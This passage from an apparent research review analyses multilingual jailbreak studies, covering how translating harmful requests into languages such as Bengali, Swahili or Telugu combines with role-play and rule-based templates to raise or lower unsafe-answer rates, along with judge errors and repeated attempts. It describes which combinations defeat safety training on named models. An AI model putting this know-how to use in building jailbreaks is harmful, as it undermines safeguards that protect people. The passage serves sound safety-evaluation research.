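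Requests can differ greatly in difficulty. *Same Model, Different Weakness*, the comparison of English and Spanish attacks, fitted a model of this type to 52,272 ratings of responses to 363 attack scenarios. The request term had a standard deviation of 1.74 in log odds. If an average request succeeded 10% of the time, a request one standard deviation easier would succeed about 39% of the time, and a request one standard deviation harder about 2%. In that study, the choice of request explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Two studies that use different requests can therefore get very different success rates from the same attack.

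The study's model also included a term for each of the 18 raters, since some people judge more strictly than others. It estimated that switching to Spanish multiplied the odds of success by 0.45 for role play and by 0.53 to 0.61 for four other techniques. Most of the drop for role play is therefore a general loss of effectiveness in Spanish, and only the remainder suggests an interaction between Spanish and role play.

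Even that further drop may not be due to role play itself. The scenario writers chose a technique for each scenario, so no scenario appeared both with and without role play. They may have chosen role play for requests where translation would have caused a larger drop anyway. VanderWeele and Knol call an effect that differs between groups "effect heterogeneity" and a difference that the second factor itself produces "causal interaction". MultiJail can measure causal interaction more directly, because every request appears both with and without the template.

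A full analysis of MultiJail would also let the effects of translation and the template vary between requests, and the effect of translation vary between languages. Otherwise, an average over the nine languages could hide differences like the one between Bengali and Javanese. When a condition has no unsafe answers, an ordinary logistic regression can't give a finite estimate of its effect. *Same Model, Different Weakness* used a Bayesian version, which keeps the estimates finite by assuming in advance that extremely large effects are unlikely.

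*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models for AI tests more generally. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the method often gives narrower margins of error than current practice if its assumptions hold.

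The report also separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. In MultiJail, the claim that GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to some requests only under the combination is about the 315 requests tested, so the choice of requests adds no uncertainty. A claim about how GPT-4 responds to harmful requests in general must account for the fact that another 315 might have given a different result.

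### Matching the scale to the question

A study that reports only the interaction term is easy to misread. Going by MultiJail's average rates, translation's odds ratio on GPT-4 was only 0.26 times as large with the template as without it. A reader could take that as proof of interference, even though the combined rate was well above the sum. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* (2022), a review of clinical trials, found that over 80% reported interactions only on relative scales and misinterpreted the interaction terms. VanderWeele and Knol advise researchers to report interactions on both relative and absolute scales. For jailbreaks, that means giving the four unsafe rates and the interaction in percentage points, with margins of error, alongside the odds ratios.

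Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how many harmful answers a fix would prevent. If OpenAI had made GPT-4 as safe in the other nine languages as in English, it would have prevented about 12 unsafe answers per 100 translated requests with the template, but only 5 per 100 without it. Someone looking only at the odds ratios, 1.7 with the template and 6.6 without it, could conclude that the fix matters more for requests without the template. The fix might still prevent more unsafe answers among those requests if they are much more common, so a developer would also need to know how often each kind occurs.

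Comparing B with L and T is enough to find the strongest attack. To decide whether separate tests are enough, a developer needs to forecast B from L and T, and should choose the forecasting rule before seeing the result. The sum L + T is a reasonable choice, because if B exceeds it, some requests fail only under the combination, and separate tests would miss them.

Odds ratios or an estimated refusal score are better for testing whether the template changes the strength of translation's effect, because they partly account for rates being limited to between 0% and 100%. However, they assume a particular shape for the distribution of hidden scores. For GPT-4, the predicted combined rate is 58% with a bell curve and 72% with a constant odds ratio, even though both predictions assume that neither attack changes the other's effect.

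## Which part is translated and whether the model can follow it

A study that combines translation with a jailbreak template can use the low-resource language for the request, the template, the answer, or any combination of them. If a Bengali request is placed inside an English template, the model has to understand a harmful question in Bengali, but the instructions meant to make it comply are in English, the language it handles best. If the template is in Bengali too, the model must also follow a long and often strange set of instructions in Bengali. Requiring an answer in Bengali tests how well the model writes the language.

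The main studies made different choices:

| Study | In another language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, main test | Request | Template |
| Deng and colleagues, follow-up test | Request and template | Nothing |
| Atil and colleagues, rule-based template | Request | Not stated for the template |
| Atil and colleagues, logical formulas | Terms in the formula | Nothing in the formula, whose form is the same in every language |
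| Huang and colleagues | Question and template | Nothing |
| Yoo and colleagues | Request and template | Nothing |
| *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* | Whole conversation | Nothing |
| Addagada | Required answer | Request and rest of the template |

In Bugnot and colleagues' study of paired transformations, which part was translated depended on the order of the transformations. When translation came second, it applied to the fictional framing as well as the request.

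Even in a plain request, the choice of which words to translate can affect how often a model refuses. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split 190 harmful requests into the words that ask for something, such as "write a guide", and the words that describe the harmful content. They translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points less often when the harmful content was in Spanish than when the asking words were. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the difference was about 5 points in three of four comparisons and close to zero in the fourth, though none of these results was significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version.

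The descriptions of harm were also longer than the words that made the request, so the models may have responded to the amount of translated text rather than its role in the sentence. But if translating a few words can change how often a model refuses, translating a whole template could too.

### MultiJail with a translated template

The best direct comparison is by Deng and colleagues, who tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. In their main test, an English role-play template around requests in nine other languages had an average unsafe rate of 80.92%. In a follow-up test, they used Google Translate to put the template in the same language as the request, and the rate fell to 58.66%, below the 72.06% for the fully English attack.

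Translation therefore made the attack stronger when it changed only the request, and weaker when it also changed the template. The model, template and requests were the same in both tests, so a researcher who ran only one could have reported that translation reinforces the template or that it interferes with it, depending on the test.

The unsafe rate fell most in the low-resource languages and least in the high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the template, which accidentally kept it from giving harmful answers. Consistent with this, Yoo and colleagues found that when they assigned roles in translated prompts, Qwen3-32B fully adopted the role less than half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

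The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. If ChatGPT had misunderstood the template, it should have given more invalid responses, or ignored the template and refused as it would a plain request. If it had understood the template but the template was less persuasive in Swahili, it should have refused more. Deng and colleagues do not separate the lost answers into refusals and invalid responses, and even that would not show which account is right, because a refusal fits both.

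Errors by Google Translate are another possibility. Machine translation had made little difference to plain requests, but a role-play template is much longer, and its effect may depend on details that machine translation can easily garble. Comparing the machine translation with one by a native speaker would have shown how much the errors mattered.

### Two attacks in ten languages

Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which mostly resisted their rule-based template in English, and four open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). They used four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese), three medium-resource ones (Arabic, Turkish and Korean) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Telugu and Swahili). They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, two standard collections.

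Neither of the study's attacks, the rule-based template and the logical formulas, uses role play. The study presented the formulas as an exercise in formal semantics and translated only the predicate names, the terms that describe people and actions. It does not state whether the rules in the rule-based template were in English or in the language of the request.

That omission matters because it leaves unclear how much the model had to understand in Bengali or Swahili. If the rules stayed in English, as in the main MultiJail experiment, the model needed to understand only the request in the other language. If the researchers translated the rules too, the model also had to follow those in that language, as in the follow-up test, where the attack on ChatGPT was weaker.

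Three results on the HarmBench requests show how far the outcomes can differ with the rule-based template:

| Model and language | Plain English | Translation alone | Template alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Swahili | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Telugu | 11.5% | 47.5% | 99.0% | 58.0% |

Translation and the template strongly reinforced each other on GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 but interfered with each other on Qwen2.5 7B. On Qwen, translating the requests into Telugu lowered the template's success rate by 41 points, and the combination did only about 10 points better than translation alone. The AdvBench requests showed the same three patterns, with a combined success rate of 67.3% for Qwen2.5 7B.

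Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the plain Telugu requests, so it must have understood many of them. It may have had more trouble with the template. The combined rate was not far from the rate for translation alone, as would be expected if the model had ignored the template.

Across all six models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for logical formulas. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest with either attack. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in languages they handle well, but not well trained to refuse them.

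### Following the template without refusing it

A more general version of this suggestion is that a combined attack works when the model can follow the prompt in the language used but has not learned to refuse that kind of prompt in that language. Translation would then reinforce the other template if it weakens refusal more than it weakens comprehension, and interfere with it if comprehension suffers more.

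Let c be the share of prompts that a model follows well enough to answer, and r the share of those that it refuses. If every remaining answer is harmful, the unsafe rate is c × (1 − r). Suppose a poorly defended model follows every English prompt and refuses 1% of them, for an unsafe rate of 99%. In Telugu it might follow 60% of the prompts and refuse 3% of those, for an unsafe rate of about 58%. A well-defended model might follow every English prompt and refuse them all, for an unsafe rate of zero. In Swahili it might follow 75% of the prompts and refuse 37% of those, for an unsafe rate of about 47%.

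Both models understand less after translation, but only the well-defended one refused many requests before it, so only that model can lose many refusals. These invented values reproduce two of the results above, but many other values would too. The unsafe rate alone can't determine both c and r, so the explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. Testing it requires measuring at least one of them separately.

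Atil and colleagues provide a rough measure of comprehension. They tested the six models on MMMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25%. These are the results for Swahili, next to the unsafe rates for the rule-based template:

| Model | Exam score in Swahili | Template, English request | Template, Swahili request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 0.0% | 47.5% | +47.5 |
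| GPT-4o | 73% | 15.0% | 37.5% | +22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 47.5% | 85.5% | +38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 94.5% | 81.0% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39% | 99.5% | 83.0% | −16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 99.0% | 72.5% | −26.5 |

As the explanation predicts, the attack grew stronger in Swahili on the three models most proficient in Swahili and weaker on the three least proficient, and it changed in the same direction on each of these models in Bengali.

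But the models with low exam scores are also the ones on which the template succeeded at least 94% of the time in English, so using Swahili could hardly raise the success rate, however well they understood it. A model with poor Swahili and strong defences in English, or good Swahili and weak defences, would help to separate the two causes, but the study includes neither.

Comparing languages within each model avoids some of this problem. For each model, one can rank the eight languages with exam scores by score and by the template's unsafe rate, then compare the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. On the HarmBench requests, the correlation is about 0.8 for each of the three weaker models, so the attack tended to work better in the languages they knew better. It is about −0.8 for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and −0.4 for Sonnet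 4, so on these models the attack tended to work better in languages they knew less well.

The change of sign fits the explanation well. Comprehension seems to limit the attack on weaker models, while gaps in refusal matter more on stronger ones. However, the comparison covers only eight languages, and the pattern doesn't fully hold on the AdvBench requests, where the correlation almost disappears for Llama 3.1 8B but keeps its sign for the other five models.

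MMMLU has no Telugu version, so this check can't include the clearest case of interference, Qwen2.5 7B in Telugu. The model probably understands Telugu poorly too, given its low scores in Bengali (45%) and Swahili (35%).

### Results that fit badly

GPT-4o's exam scores were similar in Bengali (76%) and Swahili (73%), and its unsafe rates for plain requests were also similar. Yet the rule-based template worked more than twice as often in Bengali as in Swahili. The explanation fits this result only if GPT-4o had learned to refuse the template much better in Swahili than in Bengali, and nothing else in the study supports that.

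Sonnet 4 raises a similar problem. It scored 86% on the exam in both Chinese and Korean, but the template's unsafe rate was 45.0% in Chinese and 16.5% in Korean. On GPT-4o, the template worked half as often in Spanish as in English, even though it scored almost as well in Spanish. It is hard to see why OpenAI's safety training would have covered this template better in Spanish than in English.

Results with the logical formulas were even less consistent. On Qwen2.5 7B in Telugu, the formulas had an unsafe rate of 19.0% with HarmBench requests and 77.7% with AdvBench requests, though the model's knowledge of Telugu was the same in both tests. Atil and colleagues also found that replacing the predicate names with synonyms often changed the unsafe rate substantially, for example by 33 points for GPT-4o in Telugu on AdvBench. Changing the language also changes the wording, so some of the apparent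 differences between languages may come from word choices that happened to suit the attack.

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, role play was the strongest attack technique overall, but it also lost the most effectiveness in Mexican Spanish. Poor comprehension is an unlikely reason, because models such as GPT-5 handle Spanish very well. Perhaps the role-play scenarios relied on phrasing that did not work as well in Spanish, even though the models understood it.

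### Being able to understand a request and actually doing so

An exam score measures what a model can understand when tested directly, but the model may not use that ability when it answers an odd prompt. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) examined the ability and its use separately in ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The experiment changed the spelling of 200 harmful requests but not their language. It rewrote Arabic as Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, and made similar changes to Hindi and English. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script and 25.4% in Arabizi. Most of the requests they no longer refused got off-topic answers, which made up 64.2% of all responses in Arabizi. Few of the answers were harmful.

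Bin Safi tested whether the models could understand the rewritten requests by showing them each request with four similar meanings and recording which one they rated most probable. The models did not write an answer, so they could not refuse. Qwen3 4B identified the right meaning 78.5% of the time in Arabizi, but when it had to answer the requests, it refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

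In another test, the models first converted the request back into its usual script and then answered the converted version. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and spelling, and rose most where the conversion was accurate. So the models could recover the meaning and would refuse once they had, but they often did not recover it unprompted.

Bin Safi did not test translation or templates, so the result may not apply to them. If it does, a model with a good exam score in Bengali might still fail to follow a Bengali template, and c in the calculation above could be much lower than an estimate based on exam scores.

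Comprehension can also be measured with harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. *SpeechJBB* (2026) did this for models that take spoken input, comparing speech in one language with speech that switched between two. When the speech switched languages, the models answered fewer harmless requests (55.7% instead of 70.9%) and gave more off-topic replies. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 16.39% to 20.92%, although it should have fallen if only comprehension had changed.

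If the share of harmless requests that models answered is a fair measure of comprehension, then among the harmful requests they understood, the share that got a harmful answer must have risen by about 60%. This estimate is rough because some models also refused many harmless requests. Still, the drop in refusals must have outweighed the drop in comprehension, which the explanation requires for reinforcement.

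### What happens as models learn more languages

The explanation predicts that the danger will first rise and then fall as a model's Yoruba improves. A model with very poor Yoruba is partly protected because it has trouble following the jailbreak. As its Yoruba improves, it can follow more jailbreaks, and the combined attack gets stronger if safety training in Yoruba lags behind. Once the model also learns to refuse such prompts in Yoruba, the attack should weaken again.

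Small models seem to be at the early stage. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that attacks generally worked better in high-resource languages, and attributed the low success rates in languages such as Swahili to incoherent answers rather than refusals. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused no Yoruba prompts, and the study warns that low rates of harm in Yoruba often reflect poor comprehension. Gemini 2.0 Flash had both good comprehension and a low unsafe rate in the same tests, so better comprehension does not necessarily make a model more dangerous.

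The shift from failure to refusal also appears in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which tested models that call tools and read retrieved text. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful answers in English but only 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where failures were much more common. For models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and for commercial models, refusals made up at least 70.4% of these answers in every language.

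Akinode and colleagues tested some of the strongest models in African languages, without templates. These are their average results for three Claude models from one company:

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 83.2% | 63.4% |
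| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, seems to fall between models that understand too little to answer and models that understand enough to refuse reliably. It understood the African languages well enough to give many harmful answers, but refused barely half as often as in English. Opus 4.8 refused about as often in the African languages as in English. Better comprehension can also make harmful answers more common. On locally written requests in Amharic, Grok 4.3 gave far fewer off-topic answers than the older Grok 3, but its unsafe rate was 18.4%, up from 13.1%.

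The same study also mixed English into the requests, which should have made them easier to understand. Off-topic answers became rarer, but the average unsafe rate fell slightly on all six models shown, so the models must have refused more. Mixing in English probably increased both comprehension and refusals, because English words also bring the request closer to the models' English safety training. The lower unsafe rate therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that better comprehension leads to more harmful answers.

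Some models no longer show the usual weakness in low-resource languages when given plain requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the MultiJail requests without a template on 61 combinations of models and sampling settings. In 22 of them, including every version of Grok, English had the highest unsafe rate. Only 2.2% of Grok's answers in their check showed misunderstanding, so poor comprehension was not the reason. Several GPT models were still least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

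But a model that behaves well on plain requests may still be vulnerable to the combination. Without a template, Sonnet 4 was safer in Bengali than in English, but with one it was much less safe in Bengali than in English. Predicting the combined rate requires knowing how well a model refuses templated requests in each language, and none of these tests of 2026 models put a role-play template around a request in a low-resource language.

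It is also uncertain whether models that learn more languages will automatically learn to refuse harmful requests in them. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that safety training in lower-resource languages improved older models very little, and traced the problem to pre-training. If that is right, a model has to know a language reasonably well before safety training in it can work. Deng and colleagues tested one encouraging case, SeaLLM-v2, an open model built for Southeast Asian languages. It gave safe answers to 93.7% of plain harmful requests in Thai, which its developers had trained it on, but to only 5.4% in Swahili, where most of its answers were invalid and 30.5% were unsafe.

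### Separating comprehension from refusal

A direct test would vary the languages of the request and the template separately. Each could be in English or Bengali, with the answer always required in English. Comparing a Bengali template with an English one around the same English request would show whether translating the template weakens it even when the request is easy to understand. Deng and colleagues made that comparison only with translated requests. Native speakers would need to check the translated template, because the effects of a bad translation could be mistaken for poor comprehension by the model.

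Each harmful request would also need a harmless counterpart in the same template. If a model answers harmless Bengali questions in the character and layout the template asks for, it can follow the template, and a low unsafe rate for harmful questions must come mostly from refusal. If it ignores the character or answers a different question, comprehension is the more likely problem. A few models refuse anything inside a familiar template, as Claude v1.3 did, so responses to harmless questions need the same refusal and invalid labels as responses to harmful ones.

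When Zhou and colleagues excluded the prompts that Gemini 2.5 Flash misunderstood from their test of partly translated requests, the differences in refusal hardly changed, at 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. But they warn that translation affects which prompts a model understands. The prompts that remain in Bengali may be simpler than those that remain in English, and simpler requests may be easier to refuse. Comparing only the requests that the model understands in every condition is fairer, but the result then applies only to those requests.

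The model could also translate the whole prompt into English and then answer its own translation, much as Bin Safi did with spelling. If Sonnet 4 recognized and refused the template in English, its failure in Swahili would come from not applying its defences to Swahili text. If Qwen2.5 7B gave more harmful answers after translating from Telugu, its poor comprehension of Telugu had been limiting them. The explanation predicts fewer harmful answers from Sonnet 4 and more from Qwen2.5 7B, so a change in the same direction for both would count against it.

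## How judges, answer quality and repeated attempts change the result

The same answers can make combining translation with another template appear to strengthen an attack under one judge and weaken it under another. In the October 2026 benchmarking study by Nguyen and colleagues, the same translation attack succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases according to a refusal-phrase rule, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that checked for specific and convincing answers. The 150 cases came from sending 50 requests to each of three small open models. The researchers sent each request in Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and counted only the most successful of the four answers.

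The study did not combine translation with a template, but its separate results show how much the prediction for a combination depends on the judge:

| Judge | Plain English | Translation alone | Science-fiction template alone | Sum of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 12.7% | 96.0% | 66.0% | 149.3% |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Specific and convincing | 8.0% | 2.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |

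Suppose the combination succeeded 50% of the time. Under the first judge, that would be lower than the rate for either part. Under the second, it would be lower than the rate for translation alone. Under the third, it would be higher than the rate for either part and 18 points above their sum. In practice, the combined rate would also vary with the judge. Reinforcement on this scale would be impossible under the first judge, because the two parts' rates add up to 149% and no success rate can exceed 100%.

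Many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found 31 such replies. The model had apparently treated translation as the task. These replies contain no refusal phrase, so they pass the first test. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 answers as successes, so it must have accepted at least 21 of the translations.

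In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published jailbreak of GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. The answers they got began like the reported success but contained no useful information. They also compared automatic judges with human labels for 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the refusal-phrase rule overstated success by an average of 0.48, and it tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order from people.

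The 2026 study uses Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions, but with a different language model as the judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate this combination against independent human labels, so the 2.7% figure could be too low.

### When errors differ between conditions

A judge can make mistakes without creating a false interaction. Let a be the true unsafe rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge labels correctly, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The reported rate is t × a + f × (1 − a), as Nguyen and colleagues show in their appendix. If t and f are the same in all four conditions, the constant term f cancels out of B − L − T + P, and the reported interaction in percentage points is t − f times its true size. With t at 95% and f at 5%, a true interaction of 10 points appears as 9, and a true interaction of zero stays zero.

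On the odds scale, however, a judge's errors can make translation and the template appear to reinforce each other when they don't. Suppose the true rates are 1% for plain English, 10% for translation, 50% for the template and 91.7% for both. Translation then multiplies the odds by 11 with or without the template. The same judge would report 5.9%, 14%, 50% and 87.5%, so translation would appear to multiply the odds by 2.6 without the template and by 7.0 with it. This difference arises because the judge's errors inflate the low rates most.

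If the errors differ between conditions, even the percentage-point scale goes wrong. In the following invented example, the true effects of translation and the template simply add up. The judge mistakes every reply that only translates the request for a harmful answer, and such replies occur only when the request is in another language:

| Invented example | Plain English | Translation alone | Template alone | Both | Sum of the gains |
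|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 2% | 10% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| Reported, if 30% of replies to translation alone and 5% to both only translate | 2% | 40% | 40% | 53% | 78% |
| Reported, if 5% of replies to translation alone and 30% to both only translate | 2% | 15% | 40% | 78% | 53% |

The second row appears to show 25 points of interference and the third 25 points of reinforcement, but neither effect is real. The second row may be more realistic, because a model can mistake a bare Zulu sentence for a translation exercise, while an English template around it gives the model a different task. Nobody seems to have counted the replies that make this mistake both with and without the template.

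Templates can cause judging errors. A model playing a villain may produce offensive text without answering the question, and Souly and colleagues found that older judges tended to give credit for toxic content alone. Judges can also miss harm inside a story. That may be why the trained classifier counted no successes for the science-fiction template while the language-model judge counted 56, although the two may define success differently.

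Deng and colleagues checked the accuracy of MultiJail's judge, GPT-4, only in their pilot. They compared its labels with human ones and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The pilot used plain requests, so the check did not cover answers given in character. They instructed GPT-4 to label a response unsafe if it contained unsafe content or directly responded to the harmful query, and an in-character answer could meet that definition without helping anybody. Some of this error should cancel when T is subtracted from B, because both used the same template.

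Language may affect the judge as well as the model under test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, cites earlier findings that model judges are especially inconsistent in low-resource languages. In *IndicSafeEval*, however, the judge agreed with native speakers about as well in Bengali (a kappa of 0.84) as in Hindi (0.84) and Marathi (0.81) when the labels were safe or unsafe. Agreement was lower for graded scores. A judge may therefore measure the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali well enough but still assess their usefulness poorly.

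### Ending refusals without getting a useful answer

A combination can end more refusals than its parts predict and still produce fewer useful answers than the template alone. Here is another invented example, with 100 requests in each condition:

| Invented example | Plain English | Translation alone | Template alone | Both | Sum of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 2 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
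| Answered usefully | 2 | 5 | 36 | 30 | 39 |

A researcher who counted refusals would report reinforcement, and one who required useful content would report interference. Both could be right, because counting refusals measures only the model's willingness to answer, while requiring useful content also measures its ability. Addagada used a judge that required useful content and attributed the weaker results in other languages partly to poorer answers. MultiJail's judge did not require usefulness, so its evidence of reinforcement on GPT-4 mainly concerns willingness.

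To measure ability separately from refusal, Souly and colleagues gave a model without safety training harmful requests altered by 37 jailbreaks. Since that model would answer anyway, any fall in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on ability. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower performance the most. Running all four conditions on a model without safety training would similarly show whether translation and a template together damage answers more than their separate effects suggest.

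There is good evidence that jailbreaks reduce answer quality less in stronger models. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and found average losses of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. These figures may slightly understate the loss for a careless attacker, because the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result.

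The loss also depended on the type of jailbreak. For role play and other jailbreaks that left the request readable, it fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Sonnet 4, and mostly stayed below 10% after that. For ciphers, which made up 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, it shrank more gradually, because the weaker models often failed to decode the question. A request in a low-resource language may be more like a cipher, since the model has to recover its meaning before it can answer. But none of the jailbreaks relied on translation into a low-resource language, so this is a guess.

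The loss also depends on the task. Across the models, it averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. A preliminary test tried nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 that used tools for longer research tasks, and the average loss was 40%. Interference from poor answers may therefore persist longest in work where an early mistake spoils everything after it.

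As models improve, counting refusals and requiring useful answers should give closer results for simple questions. Some combined attacks would then be more dangerous even if refusal rates stayed the same. Poor answer quality also offers little protection against some harms. A fraud plan has to be workable, but a threatening message in clumsy Swahili can still frighten the person who receives it.

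### What happens to invalid responses

Researchers can keep invalid responses in the total, drop them, or, if their judge looks only for refusals, count them as successes without meaning to. When Deng and colleagues sent plain requests in Bengali to Vicuna, 74.6% of the responses were invalid, 23.5% were unsafe and only 1.9% were safe. The choice reverses the comparison with English:

| Treatment of invalid responses | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, Bengali |
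|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total | 57.1% | 23.5% |
| Drop them | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Count them as successes | 62.2% | 98.1% |

Vicuna is a model from 2023 without specific safety training, and newer models misunderstand Bengali much less often. Still, even a few invalid responses can change which of two close rates is higher. With the template, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 71.4% in Javanese and 72.1% in English, which looked like slight interference. But 6.0% of the Javanese responses were invalid, and excluding them raises the Javanese rate to 76.0%, which removes the apparent interference.

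GPT-4's results depend much less on whether invalid responses are included. In Javanese, its combined rate exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 13.7 points with them and by 13.1 points without them, so the two methods reinforce each other in either case.

Keeping invalid responses in the total correctly measures how much harmful material an attack produces, because an attacker gets nothing from an incoherent reply. Dropping them comes closer to measuring refusal, but it changes which requests are compared. Vicuna's 92.5% is based on 80 of the 315 Bengali requests, and those may be the simplest ones. Far fewer English requests are dropped, so the Bengali and English rates no longer cover the same set of requests.

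A similar problem arises when researchers exclude prompts for problems that occurred before the model answered, as Bugnot and colleagues did when a prompt had lost one of its two transformations. For the DeepSeek model, only 134 of the 520 prompts remained for the median pair of transformations. Researchers can address invalid responses by reporting the shares of safe, unsafe and invalid responses in every condition, as Deng and colleagues did, so that readers can recalculate the rates.

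### Nine languages are also nine attempts

An attacker whose request fails in Thai can try it again in Swahili. To measure this, Deng and colleagues counted a request as a success if it got an unsafe answer in any language they tried:

| Languages tried | ChatGPT, no template | GPT-4, no template | ChatGPT, with template | GPT-4, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.63% | 0.95% | 72.06% | 28.25% |
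| Three high-resource | 10.79% | 5.71% | 94.29% | 60.00% |
| Three medium-resource | 26.98% | 9.21% | 94.29% | 59.68% |
| Three low-resource | 35.24% | 22.86% | 96.51% | 68.57% |
| All nine | 44.76% | 27.30% | 99.37% | 79.05% |

These figures help estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they don't measure how much of the success is due to language, because English got one attempt per request and the other languages got nine in total. An attack with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts.

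In MultiJail, 27.30% of requests succeeded against GPT-4 in at least one of the nine languages without the template, and 79.05% did with it. If the attempts in different languages had been independent, GPT-4's rates in the individual languages would have given about 43% and 99%. The actual rates are much lower, so the same requests must often have succeeded in several languages.

Using the any-language rates for L and B would greatly exaggerate the interaction, making the attacks look more reinforcing on GPT-4 and more interfering on ChatGPT. For GPT-4, the combined rate is 7.5 points above the sum of the separate gains with average rates, but 24 points above it with any-language rates. For ChatGPT, the combined rate falls short of the sum by less than 1 point with average rates, but by 17 points with any-language rates, because the sum rises to 116%.

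Comparing the groups of three is fairer because each had the same number of attempts. Without the template, GPT-4's rate was 17 points higher for the low-resource group than for the high-resource group. With the template, the difference was 9 points. On ChatGPT, the difference fell from 24 points to 2, though rates near the maximum left little room for a difference. Language therefore still mattered on GPT-4, but it mattered less with the template, at least in percentage points.

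Nguyen and colleagues show that repeated attempts can succeed without any attack. In their main test, none of the three judges rated any of Llama 2's answers to the 50 plain English requests as successful. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, the judge that scored answers for being specific and convincing found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%.

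More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it mislabels 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will wrongly count about 9% of requests as successes after nine attempts and 39.5% after fifty.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, rewriting a request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 attempts, and the science-fiction template succeeded 32% of the time with one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave each attack five attempts, the template succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. Rewriting also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a study testing whether a combination beats the better of its parts has to give the combination and each part the same number of attempts, or it may compare the combination with the weaker part.

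For MultiJail, the fair control is nine English rewordings of each request, with and without the template, counted as a success if any of them works. Asking the same English question nine times would not be fair, because most repeats would have given the same result at the models' low-variation setting, while the nine translations gave the models nine different inputs. One way to make the rewordings is to translate the nine versions back into English, which would keep some of the same shifts in meaning.

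Wording and technique can change success rates considerably, even within English. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, three people held conversations in English with the same aims, and their success rates ranged from 79.5% to 93.8%. Deng and colleagues did not test nine English rewordings inside the template on GPT-4, so it is unknown how much of the increase in MultiJail's any-language result is due to language. If those rewordings had together unlocked close to 79% of the requests, variety alone could explain the result, but if they had unlocked only 35%, most of the increase would be due to the languages.

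## Whether one safeguard covers the combination

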